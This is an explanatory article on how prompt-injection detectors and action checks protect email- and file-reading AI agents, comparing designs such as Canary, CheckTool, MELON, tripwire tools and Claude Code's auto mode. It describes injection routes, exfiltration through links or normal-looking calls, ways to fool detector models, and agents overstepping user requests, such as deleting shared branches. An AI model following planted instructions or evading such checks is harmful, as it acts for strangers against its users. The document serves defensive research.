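# What an injection detector in front of a broadly empowered AI agent can miss, and what limits on outgoing actions add

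## How a detector sits in front of an agent, and what it can see

A prompt-injection detector is a program that checks text entering an AI agent for planted instructions. The agents considered here read email, web pages and shared documents for their users, and any of these may come from a stranger. If the stranger's text contains instructions and the agent follows them, the agent acts for the stranger with the user's accounts and permissions. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker leaves text where the AI system will read it instead of typing into the system directly. Criminals have begun to try it. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the human recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

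How much a detector can do about this depends on the information that reaches it, which in turn depends on how an agent works.

### The agent loop

In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) defines an agent as a language model that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function that ordinary software makes available to the model, such as searching the mailbox, opening a file, fetching a web page or sending a message. The model cannot run tools itself. According to Anthropic's guide for Claude developers, *How tool use works*, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, containing the tool's name and arguments. Outside software runs the operation and adds the result, called the tool output, to the conversation. The model then reads the output and picks the next step. The loop normally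 ends when the model writes an answer instead of another tool call.

Because of this arrangement, every action is first written as structured data, which other software can inspect before the action is carried out. Every tool output also joins the text from which the model works out its next request. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a survey of 78 papers on attacks and defences, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an ordinary program would keep separate inputs for separate sources. An agent holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool outputs in a single context memory with separators between them, although only the developer and the user are trusted.

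### Instructions and data in one stream

The closest older problem is SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into, for example, a website form. Parameterised queries fix it by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database engine separately, so that the engine can never execute the data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that no such fix is possible within a language model. The model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with privileges that an outsider can persuade it to use, and warns that the problem may never be fully mitigated.

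Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, find the same gap inside the model. A model converts each token into a vector, a long row of numbers, before processing it. In a standard model, a token gets the same vector whether it belongs to a command or to a document, so the model has to infer the difference from context. Developers do label each stretch of text with its source, but Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge who is speaking largely by how a passage sounds, even when the label contradicts it.

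The weakness varies in size, and model builders can reduce it. Zverev and colleagues applied a fixed rotation to the vectors of data tokens so that a model could distinguish instructions from data starting at its first layer. In open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, this raised a score for separating the two by 12 to 44 percentage points. On one set of text tasks, the average share of injections that succeeded fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. Commercial models have improved too. Anthropic's safety report for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

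Attack success rates have stayed well above zero under more realistic conditions. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) ran an agent on a real virtual machine with live test accounts for email, chat and a cryptocurrency wallet, and planted instructions in what it read. Across 169 test cases, the attacker succeeded in 10.7% to 29.6% of attempts, depending on which of five models drove the agent. Newer models have since replaced most of those five, so the figures suggest that the problem persists outside simulations but may not reflect current rates.

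### When a planted instruction can steal data

An agent that follows a stranger's instructions can do only the damage that its tools and access allow. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three conditions for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the agent then has no private data to take, receives no planted instructions, or cannot send the data out.

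Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of the three properties within a session, and an agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, such as a person's approval. Meta also widens the last property, communicating externally, to include changing state, so the rule covers actions such as payments that can do harm without leaking anything. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes much the same idea in terms from conventional security engineering. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

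An agent with broad access can read private data, read outside content and send things out, which are Willison's three conditions. This can happen without anyone being reckless, since a mailbox with a send button nearly meets all three by itself. It stores private correspondence, accepts text from anyone who knows the address, and delivers messages anywhere. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenClaw, an agent that meets all three conditions and reached hundreds of thousands of active deployments within weeks in late 2025.

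Take an assistant that has a mailbox, a company's files and access to the web. An employee asks it to summarise an email from a supplier and update the order sheet. The files and the rest of the inbox are private data, the supplier's email is untrusted content, and outgoing mail and web requests are both ways out. Whoever wrote the email (the supplier, or somebody using the supplier's account) could be after quite different things:

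- an unrequested action, such as a message the employee never asked the assistant to send;
- quiet exfiltration, in which private data, say a rival supplier's quotation, leaves the company with no visible sign and no tool call that looks out of place;
- a summary that omits a price change, brought about by a subtle instruction, which is planted text that alters what the agent reports or chooses within the user's own task.

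*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) uses a related division from an earlier benchmark. Action goals make the agent do something consequential, task-relevant goals change how it answers the user's question, and task-irrelevant goals make it work on something unrelated. Forwarding a file counts as an action in that division, so the quiet leak has no separate category. It needs one here because it is hard to detect when it differs so little from normal work.

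### Four points on the email's path

Researchers differ on how to divide up the places where a defence can act. *DefenseComposer* (2026) sorts 13 defences into three stages of an agent's workflow: model input, tool use and returned content. *PIPES* (2026) compares defences at two boundaries, when data comes back from a tool and just before a tool call runs. Sorting by the information available to the defence gives four points, which the supplier's email passes in order.

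A detector in the strict sense works after the assistant's mail tool has returned the email and before the model reads it. In the usual arrangement, as Liu describes it, a small classifier screens every tool output, and when it flags one, the system either drops that output or stops the task and asks a person. This is the easiest defence to deploy, because neither the agent nor the model has to change. The classifier normally has only the wording and formatting of one tool output. It does not usually have the employee's request, and it cannot have the agent's next move, which has not happened yet. That is little evidence for judging business correspondence, because suppliers' emails are full of legitimate requests to do things. OpenAI objects that when an injection is built on persuasion, the classifier has to recognise a lie, often without the context needed to do so.

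A tool-call detector gives the same text to a model and flags it only if reading it makes the model attempt a tool call. *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) introduces a module of this kind, CheckTool. If no call follows, CheckTool passes the text to the agent as safe. Otherwise, the system can reject the text, or have the model cut out the passages that triggered the call and pass on the rest. Because the detector observes the model's behaviour, it can catch an instruction in unfamiliar wording if that instruction works on the test model. But the trial is only a sample of that behaviour, and the real agent may react differently when it reads the text in the middle of a longer conversation.

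Next comes the action the agent proposes. By now the assistant has read the email and written a tool call, and an action check, itself a model, judges that call just before it runs. The reviewer in *PIPES* receives the user's request, a limited stretch of the conversation and the proposed call, and it denies calls that stem from directives in a tool output or that the user has not authorised. Zhao and colleagues write the general case as a gate $\mathcal{P}$ that takes the context $C_t$ at step $t$ and the proposed action $u_t$ and returns a decision:

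$$d_t = \mathcal{P}(C_t, u_t) \in \{\text{ALLOW}, \text{REVIEW}, \text{BLOCK}\}$$

where REVIEW pauses the action until a human approves it. This is a much better position than the classifier's, since the check can compare what the employee asked for with what the assistant is about to do, down to the recipient and the contents of the message. There is a gap in the formula all the same. It applies only when $u_t$ is a tool call. In the same model the agent may instead produce a reply in ordinary language, and a reply goes to the user without passing the gate.

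The last thing to check is where outgoing data is going. A check at this point has access to the address and the data, and it can be useful without determining who wrote the instruction or why. Permission controls, which are fixed rules enforced outside the model, often sit here. For example, a destination list names the only addresses to which an agent may send data. OpenAI's check of this kind, Safe Url, is meant to catch any transfer that would give a third party information from the user's conversation. The system then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Because this check comes so late, the agent may already have obeyed the planted text in other ways.

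### What a wait for tool calls will catch

A tool-call detector is well placed to catch actions the user didn't request. The email's writer needs the assistant to call a tool, and a trial reading of the email triggers an attempted call, which raises the alarm. Yu and colleagues designed CheckTool around summarizing an email, a task that should involve only reading and then writing, so any tool call is suspect.

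The order sheet complicates this case because the employee wants a tool call after the model reads the email, and the contents of that call depend on what the supplier wrote. If the supplier asks in good faith for a changed quantity, a model in a trial reading might well try to change it, and a rule that treats every attempted call as a warning would flag an honest message. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They found that existing benchmarks mostly leave them out, which makes defences that work by suppressing outside text look more effective than they are.

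Quiet exfiltration gives the detector less evidence. The leak may travel inside a call that the task would include anyway, or it may need no separate call. Willison notes that a loaded image or a link offered to the user can carry data out. The doctored summary gives the detector no evidence, because a model that reads the email and leaves out the price change has attempted no tool call. CheckTool's rule therefore classes the email as safe. The assistant then updates the order sheet, as the employee asked, possibly with the old price. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's response among the lower-consequence outcomes that its rule does not cover, though such an error might matter more to a purchasing department.

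### Counting the errors

Three rates are common in research on these defences, each with a different denominator. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that a check flags. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through, though many papers instead report the share it catches, called the detection rate or true-positive rate. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal, and it measures the whole system, including the agent.

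Even with a low false-alarm rate, most alarms can be false, because harmless items vastly outnumber harmful ones. If the assistant reads 10,000 tool outputs in a month and ten contain planted instructions, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate and a 20% miss rate would catch eight of the ten and also flag about a hundred harmless outputs. Only about one alarm in thirteen would be genuine. False alarms also accumulate within a task. When Liu replayed the 97 user tasks of a standard benchmark without any attack, they produced 339 tool outputs, or three to four per task. With that many outputs, a detector that flags one harmless output in ten would interrupt about three tasks in ten, if its errors were independent.

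A detector's miss rate differs from the attack success rate, because an injection that gets past the detector does harm only if the agent then follows it. A mediocre detector in front of a resistant model can therefore result in a very low attack success rate. Multiplying the two rates would be a mistake, since the texts that get past a detector may not be typical of injections in general. An adaptive attacker, who adjusts each attempt to the defence in place, tries to make them untypical.

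Liu replayed the AgentDojo benchmark, and Yu and colleagues tested CheckTool on it. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an agent at work in four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the chat service Slack; a travel agency; and online banking. It plants the attacker's instructions in places where outside text would naturally appear. After each run, code inspects the state of the simulated accounts to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal came about.

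The original version of AgentDojo paired user tasks with attacker goals to make 629 security cases, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number at over 900. The attack success rate is the fraction of cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Debenedetti and colleagues sometimes use a stricter measure, running several attacks on each case and counting it as lost if any of them works. A program checks the accounts, which avoids relying on a second language model as judge that the same injection might fool. This kind of check suits goals that leave a trace in the accounts, such as a sent message or a bank transfer, and Liu observes that every attacker goal in AgentDojo is an action. A defence could therefore score perfectly on AgentDojo and still let through the supplier's email with the missing price.

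## The case for screening what the agent reads

A detector checks the supplier's email before the agent reads it. If it recognised the planted instruction and kept it from the agent, the instruction could not cause a stray message, a leak or even a doctored summary, which involves no unusual action.

Before screening outside text, developers usually try the simpler step of putting tags or quotation marks around it and instructing the agent to treat it as data. This approach is weak because the model reads commands and data in one stream. A long context can dilute the developer's instruction, and planted text that is more specific or more recent can override it. GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, built a screening gate called *Canary* in response. The group keeps tags as a baseline but wants a more limited component to read outside text before any agent that can act on it.

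Even strong models sometimes follow planted instructions, and users may not notice. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, with success rates from 0.5% to 8.5% depending on the model. In most of the 41 scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent's final answer also gave no sign of the attack. The contestants could read the conversation they were attacking, so ordinary attackers would probably do worse. Still, someone who reads only the final answer has little chance of catching an attack that the answer doesn't reveal, which makes it more valuable to stop planted text before the agent reads it.

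A detector is also easy to add. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* advises developers to send each raw tool output to a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and to pass the output on only if that model reports no injection attempt. A company can add this screen, and replace it when new attacks appear, without changing the agent. Google (2025) described trained classifiers that filter malicious content out of emails and files when a user asks its Gemini assistant about them. These classifiers are the first of Google's five layers of defense, which also include user confirmation and the removal of suspicious links.

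### How Canary works

Canary decides whether each input is safe enough to pass to the agent. The developer starts with a harm policy, which defines harm for the task, describes the kind of input and guides the detectors. GitHub Next wrote one policy for prompt injection and another for malicious software packages, and the rest of the system is the same for both.

An optional pre-check can then block obvious cases. GitHub Next found regular expressions (fixed text patterns) too brittle and too prone to false alarms, so it is experimenting with a small trained classifier instead.

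The remaining inputs go to three detectors, each running on a fairly cheap language model. The detectors have no tools and may answer only "harmful" or "harmless". A coordinator checks that the answers are valid and lets the input through if at least two are "harmless". Any other outcome blocks it, including one in which one detector answers "harmful", another answers "harmless" and the third returns something garbled. GitHub Next prefers to err toward blocking because a person can review a blocked input later, whereas an input let through by mistake may reach a much more capable system.

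In June 2026 the group tested several versions on 590 inputs, half of them harmful. The table gives the results for three.

| Detector or detectors | Harmful inputs missed, of 295 | Harmless inputs blocked, of 295 | Tokens used | Sum of billing multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 3 (1.0%) | 0 | 18.8 million | 27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 mini | 4 (1.4%) | 0 | 31.3 million | 12.33 |
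| Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5 mini | 4 (1.4%) | 3 (1.0%) | 29.9 million | 6.66 |

The best cheap ensemble came within one input of the stronger model. It used about 1.7 times as many tokens, because three models each read everything, but its calls had much lower billing multipliers. GitHub Next warns that these multipliers reflect GitHub Copilot's billing policy at the time, and that an ensemble is not always cheaper. Even the single detector averaged about 32,000 tokens per input. Emails are usually far shorter than the software changes and whole conversations in this test, so screening a mailbox should cost less per item.

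Only 190 of the 590 test inputs concerned planted instructions. These were conversations with AI models. Half contained attacks from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, and GitHub Next made the harmless half by removing the injections from those same conversations. The other 400 inputs tested whether malicious software could be recognised. The 200 harmful examples were changes to Python packages from a collection by the security company Datadog, which found most of its samples with its own scanner, GuardDog. GitHub Next produced the 200 harmless examples by comparing successive versions of benign packages.

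Pairing the conversations prevents a detector from scoring well just by recognising a suspicious topic. But a conversation with the injection removed may contain no honest request that resembles one, so the test may understate false alarms on business email. The attacks were also relatively mild. Dziemian and colleagues published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight model, and none of which had transferred to a closed-source model. All the detectors in the table are closed-source models. Recognising an attack is a different task from resisting it, but stronger attacks could well have led to more misses.

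GitHub Next pools the two datasets in its results, so the ensemble's miss rate for injections could be anywhere from 0%, if none of its four misses were injections, to 4.2%, if all of them were. The ensemble raised no false alarms on 295 harmless inputs, but that result is statistically compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%, which was enough to make most alarms false in the earlier mailbox example.

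### Blocking the text or warning the agent

Anthropic responds differently to an alarm in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe on the company's servers that scans tool outputs, including files, web pages and command results, before they enter the agent's context. When an output looks like an attempt to take over the agent, the probe lets it through but adds a warning telling the agent to treat the content as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default for interactive terminal sessions, so many programmers now use the probe.

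Suppose the detector wrongly flags a legitimate email from the supplier. Under Canary's rule, the employee gets no summary until someone reviews the email. With a warning, the agent can still write the summary and update the order sheet, perhaps with more caution than necessary. A false alarm does much less harm with a warning, so the developer can use a more sensitive detector.

When the detector correctly flags an email, blocking it is safer than warning the agent, because a warned agent still reads the whole email and may not heed the warning. GitHub Next's objection to tags also applies to warnings, which are text in the context window too. Anthropic supplements the warning with a separate check of the actions the agent then attempts, and this check has no access to the tool outputs. The company recommends that outside developers withhold flagged content from the agent.

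Results from Anthropic's browser extension suggest that the response to an alarm can matter a good deal. There too, classifiers scan incoming content and adjust the model's behaviour when they detect an attack. Anthropic tested the extension with an adaptive attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Opus 4.5 alone, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. Anthropic had worked on both the classifiers and the intervention that follows an alarm, so it is unclear from these figures how much each contributed.

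With newer models, a probe has fewer successful injections left to prevent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports tests by an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 injection scenarios ten times each. No attempt succeeded with auto mode on. Without these safeguards, the average success rate against the latest Claude models was 0.09%, or about one attempt in 1,100. The model therefore accounted for most of the resistance in this test, though the attacks had been optimised against an older Claude model.

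### Google DeepMind's experiments with Gemini

Early results for classifiers were much less encouraging. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested four kinds of classifier with Gemini 2.0. The attacker tried to leak a user's passport number through a calendar update. Three automated methods searched for effective attack texts, first against Gemini without the defence and then with it. An attack counted as successful only if Gemini carried it out and the classifier missed it. The ranges below cover the three search methods.

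| Classifier | What the classifier received | Success of attacks developed without the defence | Success of attacks developed against the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | The retrieved text | 65–99.8% | 62–75% |
| Self-reflection, using Gemini itself | The retrieved text and Gemini's response | 18–44% | 26–66% |
| Retrieved data classifier, using a separate model | The retrieved text and Gemini's response | 0.4–68% | 5–15% |
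| User instruction classifier, using a separate model | The user's request and Gemini's response | 0.2–0.4% | 0–3% |

The perplexity filter measures how improbable a text's wording is. It can catch strings of near-random words but has little basis for flagging an attack written in fluent sentences. Self-reflection did better, although it became less effective once the attacker adapted. Oddly, adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones against the retrieved data classifier. Shi and colleagues suspect that in such cases a defence can give the attacker's search a noisy signal while remaining weak against attacks developed elsewhere. If so, the 68% for fixed attacks is a better guide to the classifier's weakness than the 15% for adaptive ones.

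The most successful classifier judged only whether Gemini's response was plausible given the user's request, without reading the retrieved text. That makes it closer to an action check than to a screen on incoming content, so its success counts against screening text in isolation. But the researchers expected it to struggle when the attacker's goal resembles the user's, and they did not measure how often it would flag legitimate actions.

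They did measure false alarms in earlier tests on Gemini 1.5, where the retrieved data classifier received the whole prompt. They used 1,000 spam emails without injections and asked for ten summaries of each. The classifier flagged 31.1% of these harmless cases with the Pro version of Gemini and 82.1% with the smaller Flash version. It ran on ShieldGemma, a model trained to spot unsafe content, and the researchers thought spam resembled its training material. In a separate experiment, ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on a set of authentic emails. These results suggest that a false-alarm rate can depend heavily on which harmless texts the testers choose.

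Self-reflection was also sensitive to setup. Its detection rate ranged from 22.8% to 81.6% across three ways of describing prompt injection to the model. Detection rose by 68.2% when the model received the full prompt instead of the retrieved text alone, which supports the view that a detector works better when it knows what the user asked for.

The same experiments offer some support for warnings. Shi and colleagues followed every retrieved text with an instruction telling Gemini not to reveal private information. Even when the attacker adapted to this, attacks succeeded in only 0 to 10.8% of cases, compared with 60 to 98% when the researchers put an explanation and examples of injections before the retrieved text. With Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections, the warning cut the success rate of the strongest attack from 94.6% to 6.2%. Using this warning every time would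 get in the way when a user wants to share private data. Adding it only when a detector flags the text could partly avoid that problem.

### Manipulating the detector

A detector that reads hostile text gives the attacker a second model to manipulate. Shi and colleagues raised this concern about their retrieved data classifier, because an email can contain instructions for the classifier as well as for the agent. Their user instruction classifier doesn't read the email, so it isn't directly exposed. An attacker could still try to make the agent write a tool call that misleads this classifier, but that requires manipulating the agent first and then the classifier.

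A detector can be trained to recognize text aimed at the detector itself. *WARD* (2026) describes a guard model for web agents that was trained further on 10,500 malicious examples with such text added, so that it would treat the text as a sign of attack. This should help most when a real attempt resembles the training examples.

Canary's design limits what a manipulated detector can do. The detector has no tools, so it cannot send or delete anything. It also cannot pass the attacker's instructions to the agent, because it may return only one of two words. GitHub Next advises developers to use only this structured decision and disregard any reasoning from the detectors. An attacker also gains little by making a detector produce nonsense, because the input still needs two "harmless" votes.

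The verdict itself remains exposed. "Harmless" is a permitted answer, and it is all the attacker needs from two of the three models. If a text misleads each model with probability $p$, and the models err independently, the chance that it passes is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3$$

For $p = 10\%$ this is 2.8%, a clear gain over a single detector. If the same texts tend to mislead all three models, the figure rises towards 10%. Dziemian and colleagues found attack strategies that worked on several model families and in 21 of their 41 scenarios. Those strategies targeted agents, but they give some reason to expect detectors built on similar models to share weaknesses. GitHub Next's own test does not settle whether they do, because the competition's contestants were trying to steer agents and had no reason to write text to fool Canary's detectors. GitHub Next lists tracking correlated failures across model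 families as a possible next step.

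## The case for watching what the agent tries to do

Planted text can take any wording, and detectors that judge text often fail on wording they were not built for. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested a detector made of fixed text patterns on 8,276 attack prompts from three academic benchmarks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to override its instructions, but only 35 to 45% of subtler attacks without such keywords. Trained classifiers can fail when the language changes. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) tested two on English, Kurdish and Arabic text. One flagged 97.5% of the harmless Kurdish texts as attacks, and the other caught about 1% of the attacks in each of the three languages. Canary's language-model detectors are much stronger than either classifier, but they too have to recognise an attack from its text.

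To move money or send a file, a hijacked agent must normally write a tool call that specifies the recipient. A transfer to an unknown account looks the same whether the planted text was in Kurdish or English. Rassul and Rashid trained a simple classifier on 30 features of an agent's behaviour, such as how many tools it called and whether it gathered data before changing anything. Trained only on English attacks, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.997 out of 1 on attacks in other languages. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms. The researchers used only attacks that had set off their own traps, so the score may not hold for attacks that avoid them.

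Watching behaviour also avoids stopping work over attacks that would have failed. *MELON* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an agent running on GPT-4o. With no defence, the agent completed 69% of its users' tasks while under attack, and 16% of the attacks succeeded. When a second model screened the tool outputs and ended the run at any sign of injection, the agent completed only 21% of the tasks. Anyone able to plant text could therefore halt the agent, even with text the agent would have ignored.

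### CheckTool

CheckTool, from January 2026, applies the idea in its simplest form. It treats text as safe if the text triggers no tool call in a trial reading. Yu and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo with three open-weight models and three standard attack templates. The average attack success rate was 7.9% to 10.5%, depending on the model, and CheckTool alone cut it to about 1%. These averages include a round with no attack, which counts as zero, so the rates under attack are about a third higher.

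The agents also completed fewer ordinary tasks. With no attack present, the completion rate fell from 62% to 54% for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from 49% to 33% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and from 84% to 42% for Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Few companies would accept an assistant that finishes half as much work, as Qwen3-32B did. Yu and colleagues found that a model with stronger reasoning more often mistook normal data for a trigger and cut out information that the task needed, so better models will not necessarily improve CheckTool.

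Yu and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the rule that text is safe if it triggers no tool call. Suppose a user asks the agent to pay a doctor, and planted text supplies a false payment address, so the agent pays the wrong person. The text changes only a detail of an expected call. Because it reads as a fact, not a command, nothing in it prompts the test model to call a tool. Yu and colleagues leave such attacks to future work. They add that AgentDojo concentrates on unauthorised tool use, so their results do not cover this case.

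### MELON

MELON also gives outside content to a model and looks for tool calls, but it then compares them with what the real agent is doing. It relies on a difference between normal and hijacked behaviour. An agent's next action normally depends on the user's task, whereas a hijacked agent's next action depends mostly on the planted text. Removing the user's task should therefore change the action in the first case and leave it much the same in the second. At each step, MELON does the following:

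1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual.
2. In a parallel masked run, the same model receives all the tool outputs so far, without the user's task or the agent's earlier actions. A neutral prompt tells it to summarise the material and follow any instructions in it.
3. MELON stores every call from the masked run. The masked model has no user task to finish first, so it may carry out a planted instruction several steps before the real agent does.
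4. MELON compares each of the agent's calls with the stored ones and stops the agent if any pair is similar enough.

For the comparison, an embedding model $\phi$ turns a description of each call into a vector, so that calls with similar meanings get similar vectors. MELON raises an alarm if, for some call $c$ from the agent and some stored call $h$,

$$\frac{\phi(c)\cdot\phi(h)}{|\phi(c)|\,|\phi(h)|} > 0.8$$

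For emails, MELON compares only the recipients, because two runs of the same attack may word the message differently. If no pair passes the threshold, MELON treats the step as safe and lets the calls run.

The main difference from CheckTool is that a call in the masked run is not enough to raise an alarm. Zhu and colleagues considered raising an alarm on any such call but rejected that rule, because many planted instructions produce a call in the masked run but fail to divert the real agent.

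With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON reduced the average attack success rate from 16.1% to 0.24%. For the strongest of the four attack templates, the rate fell from 51.0% to 0.95%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 68% of its tasks with MELON and 80% without it. MELON's masked run also roughly doubles the number of model calls the developer pays for.

MELON raised a false alarm on nine of the 97 harmless tasks, or 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to act on outside text, for example by paying a bill or working through an online to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms point to real risks, because the agent would be following instructions that nobody had verified. They have a point, but people want to delegate work like paying bills. The supplier's email is the same kind of case, since the employee wants the order sheet to reflect what the supplier asks for.

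Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48, the agent's reply met the attacker's goal, for instance by persuading the user to make an expensive purchase. MELON missed these because it checks only tool calls. (Liu classed all of AgentDojo's attacker goals as actions, but a reply was evidently enough for some of them.) In ten more, the real agent reused information that the masked run fetched again, so the calls did not match. In the other eight, an agent invented information or called a tool that didn't exist.

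The paper's subtitle describes MELON as provable. This refers to an extension with $n$ masked runs, each under a different neutral prompt, which raises an alarm if the average similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$. If the runs are independent and the expected similarity for harmless actions is $\mu_B$, below $\theta$, then

$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le e^{-2n(\theta-\mu_B)^2}$$

A similar bound holds for misses if the expected similarity for attacks is above $\theta$. With $n = 100$, $\theta = 0.5$ and $\mu_B = 0.3$, the bound on false alarms is about 0.03%. A hundred extra runs per step would take a lot of compute, though, and runs of one model on the same text are unlikely to err independently. The bound on misses doesn't help with an attack that works through the reply, however many masked runs are added, because there is no call to compare.

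### Tripwire tools

A tripwire tool is a fake tool that no legitimate task needs. The developer lists it among the agent's real tools, and an attempt to use it suggests that someone has hijacked the agent. The idea comes from conventional network security, where defenders set up decoy files and servers that only an intruder would access.

Rassul and Rashid's AgentShield adds three such tools, whose names refer so plainly to data theft or administrator access that an honest agent has no reason to choose them. Calling one only returns an error and raises the alarm. AgentShield also plants five fake credentials and looks for them in outgoing calls, and it compares account numbers, email domains and web addresses with lists of approved values. If a call sets off none of these checks, AgentShield treats it as safe. The checks take less than 50 milliseconds per call and need no extra model.

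Rassul and Rashid made 512 attack attempts on each of four models. AgentShield raised an alarm in 26 to 37% of them, largely because the models ignored most of the planted text. When the agent followed the attacker's instructions, AgentShield caught 117 of 129 cases (90.7%) with GPT-4o-mini and all 125 with GPT-5-mini. The second figure is hard to interpret, because elsewhere in the paper GPT-5-mini has an attack success rate of zero even without a defence. Presumably the 125 cases include some in which the agent began to obey but never reached the attacker's goal. AgentShield raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs with GPT-4o-mini.

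The fake tools, or tripwires, contributed less to this than the lists of approved values. They fired between 0 and 59 times per model, while the lists fired between 105 and 127 times. Most of the protection therefore came from fixed rules about where money and data may go, and someone has to write those rules for each workplace. Still, the fake tools were surprisingly hard to avoid. Agents called them 87 times even when planted text warned that one of them was a trap. Munirathinam has built a similar detector but has published only unit tests for it, so there is little other evidence on how well tripwires work.

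Rassul and Rashid acknowledge that an attack using only approved tools, values and recipients passes every layer, because "a normal-looking call has nothing to flag". An attack that needs no call also passes.

### The action check in Claude Code

In Anthropic's Claude Code, auto mode instead uses a model to judge each proposed call against what the user asked for. This check replaces permission prompts, 93% of which users approved. Anthropic tuned it mainly for agents that overstep while trying to help, such as one that deletes shared code branches after a vague request to tidy up. Planted instructions can lead to the same kinds of call, and the check can block them regardless of the cause.

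The check receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes everything the agent writes to explain itself, because a persuasive explanation could lead the check to a bad decision. It also removes all tool outputs, because planted text arrives in them. When Anthropic tested other arrangements on real cases of overstepping, putting the explanations and tool outputs back made the check less accurate. With only the tool calls, the check missed the fewest cases but blocked things that users had plainly requested. The chosen design also has a limitation. Without tool outputs, if the agent cancels a job by its number, the check cannot tell whether the number came from a search or the agent made it up.

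Many actions never reach this check. Reading and searching files skip it because they change nothing, and so do actions that the user has specifically allowed in advance. Edits to files inside the project folder skip it too, on the grounds that programmers can review and undo them with version control. The remainder, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere, go through two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only if it flags the call does a second stage examine the same material with written reasoning. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

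| | False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls | Misses on 52 real overeager actions | Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through roughly three times as many harmful actions. For programmers that may be a reasonable tradeoff, since the first stage alone would block one harmless call in twelve. False alarms also disrupt the work fairly little, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can look for a safer way to do the task, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

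The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the check's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its side effects.

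The 5.7% comes from leaks Anthropic generated for the test, such as posting sensitive data to an outside site. Many disguised the data, but each still involved a call the check could judge. A leak without a suspicious call is harder to catch.

Anthropic later hired the safety company Apollo Research to attack the check. Over two weeks, Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of those that worked. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. The improved check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

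The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, so the result on the unseen set is better evidence that the improvement generalises. Anthropic did not report whether false alarms rose. More context helped here, although adding tool outputs had made the check worse in earlier tests. A likely reason is that the new information was facts about the project and the destination, with no text that an attacker could write freely.

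### An independent stress test

Results were much worse when outside researchers chose harder cases. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. No attacker was involved. The researchers varied how directly each request named the action, how many targets it might cover and how risky the setting was. Each request had a fixed list of permitted targets, surrounded by similar ones that belonged to other people or projects.

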